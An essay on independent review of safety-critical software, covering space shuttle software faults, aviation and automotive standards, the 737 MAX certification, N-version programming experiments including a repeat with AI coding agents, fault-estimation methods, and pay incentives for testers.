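To catch this fault, a test had to run both programs together from startup, with a realistic model of the shuttle's telemetry. Even then, it would have missed the fault 66 times out of 67. Garman says a tester who saw the fault would be tempted to try again, find that it had gone away, and attribute it to a quirk of the laboratory. This had apparently happened in one laboratory about four months before the launch.

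Garman blames the complexity of the system and doubts that any method could rule out such mistakes, so there is no reason to be confident that an outside reviewer would have found this one. But an outside reviewer can be assigned to examine both programs together. Intermetrics had that job after 1988, and it reported four severity-1 faults where the main and backup programs met. One could have shut down all the shuttle's main engines. The other three could have destroyed the shuttle and killed the crew if the crew had needed the backup during an abort on the way to orbit. The developers' inspections were unlikely to find such faults, because the developers accepted the other company's description of its software without checking it.

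### The fault outside the reviewer's remit

The Council's committee was still at work when the software failed in flight. NASA had sent Endeavour to catch Intelsat VI, a communications satellite that a rocket had left in the wrong orbit in 1990, and attach a new motor. The astronauts failed to catch it on two days. During their third approach, the computer couldn't calculate the next engine firing. Jonathan's Space Report (1992), a spaceflight newsletter, dates this approach to 13 May 1992.

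The calculation, called Lambert targeting, takes the shuttle's current position, its destination and the time available, and works out the necessary change in speed and direction. The program did this by repeated approximation within set limits. It stored the shuttle's position and velocity in double precision, which keeps roughly twice as many digits as single precision, but stored the limits in single precision. This mismatch kept the approximations from settling on an answer.

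The same routine had worked 35 times earlier in the flight, according to *Lessons Learned From Seven Space Shuttle Missions* (Goodman, 2007). The crew reloaded the software and it failed again. Three astronauts were waiting in the airlock, and there wasn't enough propellant to delay the approach and still make a fourth attempt another day. Mission Control delayed it anyway. The crew flew one more orbit to collect radar data, and controllers on the ground calculated the remaining firings and radioed them up. The three astronauts then caught the satellite with their gloved hands.

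Accounts differ on how serious this was. The Council's committee says the crew nearly had to abandon the rescue. Goodman, who worked for the company that operated the shuttle, says the failure never threatened the safety of the flight. Repairing it wasn't simple, since a feature programmers added afterwards to improve the routine caused another targeting failure five days before a launch in 1993.

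Intermetrics had been looking for this kind of fault. According to the National Research Council, the board that controlled the shuttle's software had asked for a search for similar cases after an earlier report of precision problems. Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 places in the main program where a value passed between variables of different precision. It sorted them by whether the transfer lost the most significant digits, the least significant digits or nothing. Intermetrics didn't search the backup program because it lacked time and staff. Then, before a flight in 1991, the detailed analysis was limited to safety-critical functions to save resources. Lambert targeting wasn't classed as safety-critical, so nobody studied its precision problems in detail.

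The committee concluded that Intermetrics "may well have discovered" the error if it had been free to continue. This is plausible, but the interim report says that the error entered the software with a version introduced in 1991, and if Intermetrics was examining an earlier version, even a complete analysis might have missed it. Intermetrics was also searching for the error as part of its engineering work for the shuttle programme, not as the independent reviewer, although the same programme office controlled both roles.

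The decision was defensible, since most people with 3,400 cases and too little money would start with the ones that could kill someone. A fully independent reviewer on the same budget might have done the same. But the people who decided how long the review should be stood to benefit from a shorter one. An independent reviewer could have weighed the remaining risk for itself or asked someone outside the programme for more money.

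The same thing had happened on a larger scale when the contract shrank from 40 people to 24. The cut removed nine of Intermetrics' original 15 areas of work, including the software that managed the shuttle's spare equipment and the tools used to build the flight software. Guidance in orbit remained one of its areas, but in practice Intermetrics concentrated on ascent and descent, and looked at other parts only when the programme identified a pressing problem.

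A programme office can therefore weaken a review without suppressing any findings, by giving the reviewers less to examine. They will then find less, and the office can cite the small number of findings as a reason to cut the review further. There is no evidence that anyone at NASA planned this, but officials argued in 1991 that Intermetrics had found little of value, and they controlled the size of the contract.

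It is less clear whether Intermetrics could have appealed. The committee wrote that the reviewer had no higher authority to turn to if it believed something needed attention. The head of Intermetrics's avionics division had told the government's auditors that the company could go to NASA headquarters but had agreed with NASA every time. That might mean that NASA handled the recommendations well, or that a contractor didn't want to argue with the office that paid it. The committee recommended moving responsibility for the review outside the shuttle programme, but NASA kept the existing form when it made the review permanent.

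### What safety standards require

Modern safety standards ask for independence in proportion to the harm a failure could cause, but they mean different things by the word.

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, assigns each program a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them "with independence". At level B the figures are 69 and 18, at level C 62 and 5, and at level D 26 and 2. For most of these objectives, independence only means that someone other than the developer verifies the item, so a colleague with the same manager can qualify. In quality assurance, the checkers must also have the authority to ensure that the problems they find are corrected.

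ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in cars, comes closer to the Council's scheme. It grades the independence of safety reviewers on a scale from I0 to I3. An I1 reviewer must be someone other than the author. An I2 reviewer must also come from a different team and have a different immediate superior. An I3 reviewer can still be an employee of the carmaker, but must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The overall safety assessment of a system in the highest risk class, such as one whose failure could leave a driver without brakes, requires I3.

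IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification and validation, uses the Council's three kinds of independence and nearly the same list of forms, with one addition. It associates the classical form with systems whose failure could kill people or cause very large losses. But this guidance is in an annex, so it binds a project only if a regulator or contract requires it.

NASA now runs its independent verification from a facility in Fairmont, West Virginia. The 2022 edition of its software rules requires independent verification for its largest projects, somewhat smaller ones that carry important payloads, and any others the agency's head of safety selects. This takes much of the choice away from project managers, as the Council had wanted for the shuttle.

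Rules of this kind don't guarantee that the reviews take place. NASA OIG's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found that NASA had not given the facility a complete list of its software projects, so the reviewers searched NASA's websites for projects that might need a review. One project they missed was a $72 million laboratory for the space station. The project's managers agreed that it needed a review only after the auditors asked about it.

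The reviewers were also short of money. A later NASA OIG audit, *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, reports that NASA selected 17 projects for review in 2014 but could afford to review only 13. The other four, which included a satellite for measuring ice sheets, had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it. NASA had also spent more than $82 million over 20 years maintaining the Fairmont building, which it didn't own. Keeping the reviewers' budget separate from the projects protects it from project managers, but someone still has to decide how large it should be.

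The Dominion Post (2025), a West Virginia newspaper, reported that NASA planned to "significantly reduce and restructure" the programme and give it $9.9 million for the following year. The newspaper later reported that funding for the whole facility would fall from $43.3 million to $13.8 million. The facility has survived, and in August 2026 an engineer who had worked there as a contractor became a civil servant along with 48 of his colleagues, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026). Teams there are now checking the vehicles for NASA's return to the Moon.

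Making the reviewers civil servants probably has mixed effects on their independence. They now work directly for the agency that buys the spacecraft, though not for the individual projects. But a manager can't get rid of them by letting a contract expire, as the shuttle programme tried to do with Intermetrics.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A program called MCAS, which relied on one such sensor at a time, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. The program did what its specification required, so this was another failure of validation.

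The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft, but it had long delegated much of this work to manufacturers' employees. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected and supervised the employees who approved designs for the FAA. They were supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In the Council's terms, this was close to an internal review, although the public might have assumed it was a classical one.

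Boeing was under strong commercial pressure. Airbus was selling a competing aircraft with more efficient engines, and Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the training turned out to be necessary. Drawing attention to a new system that could move the nose by itself would have put this promise at risk.

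The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes how information that should have reached the FAA apparently did not. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design did not change. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

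FAA staff might not have caught the fault even if they had done all the work themselves. A committee appointed by the Department of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and recommended keeping delegation, partly because the manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft best. The Council saw the same advantage in internal reviewers. But in 2012 the people who knew about the simulator test were the people whose job was to protect the regulator's interests, so the problem wasn't a lack of knowledge about the aircraft.

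In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the employees who act for it and barred manufacturers from interfering with their work. Boeing also reorganised the unit so that its members no longer answered to the managers of the aircraft programmes. In 2024, a panel of experts examined the new arrangement and found that retaliation had become harder but was still possible, particularly through decisions about salaries and whom to lay off first.

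## What a second team adds

Suppose a program contains 100 faults. If the developers miss 10% of them, ten remain, and if the reviewers miss 20% of those, two remain. In general, if developers miss a share *a* of the faults and reviewers miss a share *b* of those, the share that remains after both is *a* × *b*.

The formula can give the wrong answer if *b* is measured on ordinary code. Reviewers might miss 20% of the faults there, but the ten faults that reach them are ones that careful people have already overlooked. Reviewers who think in the same way may overlook eight of the ten, so the second team would remove two faults instead of eight for the same money. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which is about AI models that review other models' code, makes the general point that when two checkers tend to make the same mistakes, the share of faults they both miss comes close to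 the share that either would miss alone.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

The best-known measurement of how much people's mistakes overlap comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The method is designed to tolerate faults in operation rather than to review software, but like adding a second review team, it assumes that people who work separately will make different mistakes.

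In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran every version on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

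Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

The students' universities don't explain this, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. More than one programmer forgot to check for one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' mathematics and thought the specification was sound.

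Their table of joint failures also shows how much *b* can vary from one checker to another. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all of those 323, so it would have had the wrong answer every time version 8 did. Version 22 was the least reliable of all, with 9,656 failures, but it failed on only 36 of the 323 and would have had the right answer for the other 89%. It would therefore have been a better check on version 8 than version 20, although it would also have raised more than 9,000 false alarms. This is an extreme case picked from a large table, but it suggests that a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can be more useful than a better reviewer who thinks the same way.

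The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) was the leading advocate of N-version programming. He and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise. The specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA experiment, and the students could use any development method. The UCLA researchers had removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process that requires diversity and sets rules to keep the teams isolated.

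In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults and never tested whether the programs failed independently. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. The longer specification also told the programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ. The reply's most persuasive evidence is that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines are a poor guide to industry, but their own experiments also used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that failures were not independent for the one problem they studied, and had said N-version programming might still be useful.

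Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults behind the joint failures and concluded that minor changes to the way teams work probably wouldn't help much. Testing may not help much either. The reply cites an experiment with eight versions of a program in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests are prone to the same misconceptions as programmers. This is worrying for any review team that relies mainly on tests.

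The dispute mattered because assuming independence allows developers to claim very low failure rates. US aviation regulators expect critical systems in airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would meet that target together if their failures were independent, since multiplying the two rates gives one failure in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates.

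*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, which wrote 69 programs in three programming languages from the 1986 specification. The researchers then ran the 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests on a million more. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had given a different explanation for their students' joint failures.

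Combining the programs still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times, a reduction of about two-thirds. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. But calculating from the same figures, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure if the programs had been independent.

### Estimating what both teams missed

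In those experiments, the researchers checked each version against a reference program. A real project has no reference program, so nobody knows how many faults there were initially, and *a* and *b* are unknown. There are two common ways to estimate them.

One way to estimate how many faults reviewers have missed is to plant some on purpose and see how many they find. Suppose a manager plants 50 faults, and the reviewers find 40 of them along with 80 real ones. They have caught 80% of the planted faults. If they also caught 80% of the real ones, there were 100 real faults, and 20 remain undiscovered.

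This estimate is accurate only to the extent that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Planted faults are often too easy, because a wrong sign or a missing line is simpler to insert than a misunderstanding about how a railway works. If the reviewers in the example caught only half of the real faults, there were 160, and 80 remain instead of 20. Planted faults that are harder to find than real ones would make the estimate too high. Shared blind spots make the estimate less reliable, because people can only plant the kinds of faults they have thought of. The manager also has to make sure that someone removes all 50 planted faults afterward.

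The other method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Suppose two reviewers work separately on the same program. One finds 30 faults, the other finds 24, and 18 of the faults are found by both. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the faults, there were 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so four remain unfound.

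The calculation assumes that one reviewer finding a fault doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. But some faults are easy for everyone to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. Faults that neither reviewer can recognise don't affect the estimate. If the program contained another 20 of those, the reviewers would still find 30 and 24 faults, with 18 in common, and estimate that four remained, when the true number was 24.

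Reviewers with different skills cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one reads code and the other runs simulations, they may find only nine faults in common, and the formula then gives a total of 80. A manager who deliberately chooses such reviewers will probably find more faults. That seems worth the overestimate, which at least encourages people to keep looking.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, studied how AI reviewers overlap, using 150 errors planted in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 samples. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors. When GPT-5.4, a different company's model, did one of the two reviews, the pair found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a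 more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

Song's results also need caution because he is the only author and the same-model reviews have no raw output to check against. He excluded one run because he couldn't confirm that its records were unedited model output. Still, it would not be surprising if AI reviewers offered few different opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. A more accurate AI reviewer could therefore share more blind spots with the model that wrote the code than the reviewer it replaced.

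### Projects with and without reviewers

Researchers have also compared real or realistic projects. They mostly agree that independent reviewers find problems earlier, particularly in requirements, but disagree about whether the finished software is any better.

The least favourable result comes from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which studied software for supporting satellites from the ground. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* compared two projects that had independent reviewers and went into operation in 1981 with two similar projects from about two years earlier that had none. The reviewers were to check the requirements and design, run their own tests, and report every problem they found without fixing any. They worked for the same company as the developers, but in a different part of it. An average of 1.1 reviewers were at work, and their effort came to between 16% and 18% of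 the developers'.

The laboratory set seven measures of success in advance, and the reviewers clearly succeeded on one. The share of all recorded errors that were requirements errors was 84% to 90% smaller than in the earlier projects. Most of the other figures hardly changed.

| | Two earlier projects | Two projects with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Design errors that involved several components | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
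| Errors found after acceptance testing began | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
| Errors found in operation | 3.4% and 5.3% | 5.0% and 6.9% |

Both reviewed projects had more errors per line in operation than was usual for this kind of software. They also cost about 85% more than the two earlier projects. The earlier projects must have been unusually cheap, though, because development on the reviewed projects, excluding the reviewers, cost only about 30% more than the average for similar work. Page attributes part of that 30% to the time developers spent dealing with the reviewers, which was supposed to add about 10%.

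Page calls the experiment "a management headache". The developers were already on bad terms with the analysts who set the requirements, the people who ran the final tests and the staff who allocated computer time, and the reviewers became one more adversary. IBM's managers thought this kind of relationship useful on the shuttle, but in this experiment one or two reviewers had to share scarce computers with developers facing a launch deadline.

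Four projects are too few to be conclusive, and the teams may have differed in ability. One of the reviewed projects had 10.6 errors per thousand lines before acceptance testing, compared with 7.9 in one of the earlier projects, so it may have started with worse code. Page also admits that his colleagues made many mistakes when they first tried the method. He expected it to pay for itself on larger ground projects and on flight software. A published abstract of the study, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, limits its negative conclusion to "these cases".

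A later experiment had a better design and the opposite result. NASA's Langley Research Center paid for a study at Virginia Tech in which two groups developed software from the same requirements, and only one had independent reviewers. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (Arthur, Groener and colleagues, 1998) reports that the group with reviewers detected errors earlier and took significantly less time on average to remove them. That group's finished program was also substantially more robust when tested for correct operation.

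Giving both groups the same task removes one of the main weaknesses of Page's comparison. But there was only one group of each kind, and if the reviewed group had better programmers by chance, the results would look much the same. Statistical tests on the faults can't rule this out, because even a hundred faults from one team are evidence about only that team. The reviewers were also extra people, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have done as much good by joining the developers.

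The case study of the system that prepared updated flight data on the day of a shuttle launch is weaker evidence than either. Intermetrics, the shuttle's outside reviewer, checked the system's development. In *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) counted 695 errors listed in 100 of the reviewers' reports. When the reviewers had the usual documents from the start, they found 88% of their eventual total before coding began, but only 25% when early documents were missing.

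The researchers concluded that the review had reduced the project's cost, but they had no data on what the errors cost to fix and didn't rank them by severity. They relied on earlier estimates that errors become more expensive to correct as a project goes on. Their main result is close to a truism, because reviewers can't find errors in a design document that doesn't exist. They also had no comparison project without reviewers, so they couldn't tell when the developers would have found the same errors themselves. McCaugherty, one of the four authors, worked for Intermetrics.

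In *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) studied the outside review of the shuttle's flight software over a much longer period. NASA released 22 versions of that software up to 1999, ten of them after the review began in 1988. By mid-1999 the reviewers had filed 777 reports, most of them about minor matters such as errors in documentation. Of the 164 more serious reports, 64 led to no change, 20 concerned the developers' testing, and 80 proposed changes to the software. Thirteen of those 80 concerned faults that could have endangered the shuttle or its mission.

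Nine faults of severity 1 had flown in software from before 1988, and only one flew after that, in code that never ran. Zelkowitz and Rus regard this as evidence of the review's value, but they had no comparison group, and the developers were improving their own inspections and tools in the same years. People had also had longer to find faults in the older software. The outside reviewers were among those looking, and ten of their most serious reports concerned code older than the review, so the review itself may have made the earlier period look worse. NASA's verification facility funded part of the work.

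The same paper suggests how much outside reviewers add when the developers are already very careful. In the ten later versions, the developers of the main program recorded 886 defects before release and 209 afterwards. The outside reviewers filed 24 serious reports before release and 27 afterwards, equal to about 3% and 13% of the developers' totals for those periods. The comparison is rough because not every report turned out to be a defect, but the pattern makes sense. Before release there are many faults that anyone could find, and a second team mostly matters once those are gone.

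### Whether a review pays for itself

Zelkowitz and Rus estimate that the outside review cost $3 million to $3.5 million a year, or about 3% of what NASA spent on developing and checking the software. At that rate, the 13 most serious faults it found cost somewhat less than $3 million each. Nobody knows whether that was good value, because nobody knows how likely each fault was to cause harm or whether someone else would have caught it in time.

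Studies of return on investment have to assume answers to such questions, so their results vary widely. *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation* (Hunt, 2012), a consultant's presentation about NASA, cites a 2008 NASA study that found ratios from 1.5 to 12. That study found no common method for calculating the ratios, and even case studies that used the same method gave different answers. Zelkowitz and Rus cite a lower range, 1.3 to 1.8, from a study that McCaugherty co-wrote.

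Most of these calculations apply a rule that a fault costing $1 to fix at the start costs $10 in testing and $100 in operation. They also assume that every fault the reviewers find would otherwise have stayed in the software until it was in use. Hunt points out this assumption, and his own example shows how much the result depends on it. He supposes that a review costs 30% as much as developing the software and that fixing a fault in operation costs as much as writing 100 lines of code. The review then breaks even if it catches three faults per thousand lines. Hunt takes seven to ten to be typical of delivered software, so the review seems well worth the money.

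But if ordinary testing would have caught the same faults at a tenth of the cost, the review would need to catch 30 faults per thousand lines to break even, several times more than Hunt expects to be there. Whether a review appears worth its cost thus depends on what the developers would have found without it, and none of the ratios measures that. Hunt still concludes that independent verification is worth the cost, and says it is more about safety than money.

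The rule may also be exaggerated. In the four projects that Page studied, correcting an error in operation took about 7 to 10 times as much effort as correcting one during coding, well short of a hundredfold increase. Those projects were small, and their records don't include errors corrected during design, so the ratio between requirements and operation could be larger.

NASA's verification facility made the largest claim, reporting in 2006 that independent verification had saved NASA $1.6 billion in rework that year, nearly a tenth of the agency's budget. The facility reached this figure by multiplying the $19 million it had spent on reviewers by 83. It got the 83 by weighting 2,239 serious issues, found over several years, according to the stage at which reviewers found them. An issue found in the requirements had a weight of 200, because fixing it in operation would supposedly have cost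 200 times as much. The weights added up to 186,505, an average of 83 per issue.

According to a published criticism of this calculation, the facility divided a weighted number of issues by the unweighted number, whereas a return on investment compares money saved with money spent. The facility had no figures for what any of the issues cost to fix, so it couldn't know how much fixing them early had saved. The method also assumes that nobody else would have noticed the issues before the software was in use. If developers had found each one at the next stage of the project, the ratio would have been less than 3, and the claimed saving would have been under $57 million.

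More strangely, the claimed saving doesn't depend on how many issues the reviewers found. Because 83 is an average, it would have been the same if they had found half as many in the same proportions. The saving does depend on how early they found issues and how much NASA spent, so by this calculation NASA could have doubled it by paying the same reviewers twice as much.

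## Credit, status and pay for those who find faults

The number of faults a second team finds depends partly on what its members gain by finding them. Reviewers inside an organisation work mainly for credit and status, but both tend to go to the people who build things. Several people with long experience of software testing advise against trying to correct this by paying for each fault.

### Why builders get more of the credit

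People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, have noticed this gap in their own field. Solving the problem would make someone famous, so people who propose solutions have a motive to overlook the weak points. Finding a weak point annoys the author, and it doesn't prove much talent because most people in the field expect a new proposal to fail. Critics therefore have little reason to do more than say that a plan won't work, although the author would learn far more from a detailed account of how it fails. One person who made this argument had offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their mind. Nobody had taken up the offer, but it was on a profile page that few people were likely to read.

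Computer security does give status to people who find faults. Bounty programmes rank their best hunters, and hackers make their names at conferences by breaking things. Even in AI alignment, Yudkowsky built much of his reputation by finding flaws in other people's proposals. It may also be wrong to think that breaking things is easier than building them, since people who are good at something often underestimate how hard it is for others.

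So the gap isn't inevitable, but security specialists are numerous enough to get much of their standing from one another. Five reviewers in a company with a hundred developers have no such audience, and their work may come to look like a lesser kind of engineering. Unmitigated Risk's *The Amnesia Cycle and Why AI Is Turning Developers Back Into Testers* describes this happening to software testing. Companies gave more of the work to junior developers, and later had developers test their own software. If this one commentator's history is right, low status weakened the reviews and then helped to abolish them.

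Making criticism somebody's job probably solves part of the problem, because an author is less likely to take it personally and the critic doesn't have to worry about seeming spiteful.

### The Black Team and Knuth's cheques

IBM's Black Team is the best-known example of testers with prestige of their own. DeMarco and Lister's *Peopleware*, a book about managing software projects, describes the company as a maker of "large blue computers" in New York State. In the early 1960s, it grouped some of its better testers together to check critical software before customers received it. At first they were only slightly better than their colleagues, but they improved greatly over the next year as they came to want programs to fail. They overloaded buffers, made programs compare empty files and typed in absurd input. They also dressed in black and cackled when a program failed, and some grew long moustaches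 to twirl. Programmers wept, while other colleagues envied the fun the team was having. The team kept its character even after every original member had left.

In Tangled Webs' *The Black Team* (2002), the columnist Tim Romero writes that the first members were 10 to 20 percent better than their peers at finding faults and soon became dozens of times more effective. He gives no source and doesn't explain how anyone measured this. His account shares so many details with DeMarco and Lister's book that he may have taken much of the story from it. They admit that some of the lore "must surely be exaggerated". Solipsys' *The Black Team* tells another story about a member, which the writer heard "13th hand".

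If the story is roughly true, the testers got around the status gap by working for each other's approval. Romero says the team chose its own new members and engineers wanted to join. He also says the testers had no camaraderie with the programmers, and Easterbrook thought that sort of relationship would lead developers to withhold their drafts. Neither account mentions whether these programmers did.

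Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave outsiders similar prestige for very little money. He offered $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books, an amount he calls a "hexadecimal dollar" because 256 is written as 100 in base 16. Futility Closet's *Finders’ Fees* (2009) reports that he had written more than $20,000 in cheques since 1981 and that most recipients had framed them. Knuth's *Recent News* (2008) reports that people had cashed only 9 of the first 275 cheques he sent from the start of 2006. Recipients showed off their cheques, which let criminals see his account numbers. After closing three accounts, he replaced the cheques with certificates from an imaginary bank. The developer of an early version of Knuth's typesetting program TeX writes on TrueTeX that the real reward is recognition from Knuth.

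Wanting to impress Knuth also made people careful. In *Knuth reward check*, Huehn recalls rechecking the error he had found for months before reporting it, because he didn't want to make a fool of himself. Such care must have spared Knuth some false alarms, though a more timid reader might never have reported a real error.

But the cheques didn't get readers to check everything. In 2008 Knuth complained that he had heard nothing about several of the exercises he had worked on hardest. He suspected that readers were avoiding the difficult parts, and asked them to write to him if they had carefully checked one of these exercises and believed it was correct. A reader who spent a week on a hard exercise and found no mistake would have done something Knuth wanted but earned no cheque.

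### Paying for each fault

Employers who pay or promote testers by the number of faults they report have the same problem, and several others. Cem Kaner, writing in the trade magazine Software Testing & Quality Engineering (1999), describes a product that managers wanted to ship before it was reliable. He assigned one talented tester to look only for faults serious enough to stop the release. That tester reported as few as four faults a month, while eleven colleagues reported between 25 and 150. But the group delayed the release for six months by finding at least one such serious fault every week, and in most weeks this tester found one of them, often the only one.

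In Kaner's other example, two testers had found surprisingly few faults in the riskiest part of a product. A senior colleague spent five weeks checking it and found about five more faults. His most useful finding was that the first two testers had done good work, which helped the company decide to ship the product. It sold very well and drew few complaints.

Kaner expects testers who are judged by how many faults they report to pad their totals with trivial faults, near-duplicates and quibbles about design. They also have less time for slow investigations or for helping each other, and programmers begin to suspect that any given report is padding. Managers can't assign work fairly, because a tester with bad code to check will find more faults than one with good code. Kaner suggests that even random numbers would be a better way to rank testers.

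In Microsoft's *Larry's rules of software engineering #2*, a developer gives an example of how testers pad their count of reported faults. A tester who notices a spelling mistake and a misaligned box in the same window could put both in one report, but a tester whose performance review depends on the count will file two. The developer isn't much bothered by this and is more concerned about reports of things that aren't faults. If these don't count towards the tester's total, the tester has a reason to argue every time a developer says the program is meant to work that way.

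Counting only the reports that lead to a correction would also be unfair. Microsoft's *Bug counts as key performance indicators (KPI) for testers* points out that a fault is still a fault even if managers decide not to fix it. NASA waived most of the severe faults that Intermetrics found in the shuttle's abort software, so a contract that paid only for corrections would have paid nothing for those faults at the time.

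Suppose a company pays $100 for every fault, and a reviewer works 40 hours a week. A trivial fault takes one hour to find and a serious one takes 20. The reviewer can earn $4,000 a week by finding 40 trivial faults, or $200 by finding two serious ones. Splitting each trivial fault into two reports would raise the $4,000 to $8,000.

The company then pays according to severity, with $50 for a trivial fault and $2,000 for a serious one. A serious fault now pays 40 times as much as a trivial one and takes only 20 times as long to find, so the reviewer has a reason to look for serious faults. But the reviewer can also gain $1,950 by persuading somebody that a trivial fault is serious, which is much easier than finding a serious one.

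The higher reward also makes collusion more tempting. A developer could plant a fault, tell the reviewer where it is, and share the money. If *R* is the reward, *p* is the chance that the company discovers the scheme, and *L* is what the two would then lose between them, planting pays when

(1 − *p*) × *R* > *p* × *L*

Suppose each planted fault has a 1% chance of being discovered, and the two would lose $50,000 in wages while they looked for new jobs. Their expected loss is $500 per fault. On average they would collect $99 from the flat $100 reward and $1,980 from the $2,000 reward, so only the larger reward makes planting profitable. Planting becomes profitable when the reward exceeds about $505. The company could keep paying $2,000 without making planting profitable if it raised the chance of discovery above about 4%, perhaps by checking whether one reviewer keeps finding the same developer's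 faults.

The calculation assumes that neither person has a conscience, and that the developer doesn't mind having written a serious fault. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of developers planting faults to share a reward. The possibility still matters for safety-critical software because paying more for severe faults makes the most dangerous ones the most profitable to plant. Managers who seed faults to test a review keep a list of them, but if the colluding reviewer falls ill, the only other person who knows about the fault is the developer, who won't want to explain how it got there.

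### Paying for what is easy to measure

Better weights can't fix all of this, because some of a reviewer's most useful work doesn't produce a fault to count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, provide the standard economic analysis of such jobs. They consider an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure badly or not at all. With one measured result *x*, which depends on effort and chance, the employee's pay *w* is

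*w* = *β* + *αx*

where *β* is a fixed wage and *α* is the extra pay for each unit of the result. The employee weighs this pay against the cost of the effort and the risk that bad luck will reduce *x*. In the main version of the model, the cost depends on total effort across all the tasks, so more work on one of them makes work on the others more burdensome. Raising *α* then draws attention away from everything *x* leaves out. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the best value of *α* can be zero. The employer should then pay a fixed wage, even though *x* is easy to measure and employees would respond strongly to a bonus.

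The economists give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. She tampered with what her employer was measuring, though this isn't the same as planting faults.

For a reviewer, *x* is the number of faults. If trivial faults pay $100 and take an hour to find, a reviewer who spends an hour thinking about the design instead gives up $100. A reviewer on a fixed wage loses no pay by doing so, and can do whatever seems most useful. A fixed wage relies on reviewers working reasonably hard without a bonus. Knuth's readers apparently did so for the honour, at least on the parts they found manageable.

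Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the other tasks in another. A company could do this by paying one group for each fault it finds and another a salary to study the design. They use similar reasoning to explain why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. Paying bounties to outsiders and salaries to internal reviewers is a similar arrangement.

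### Whether developers take more care

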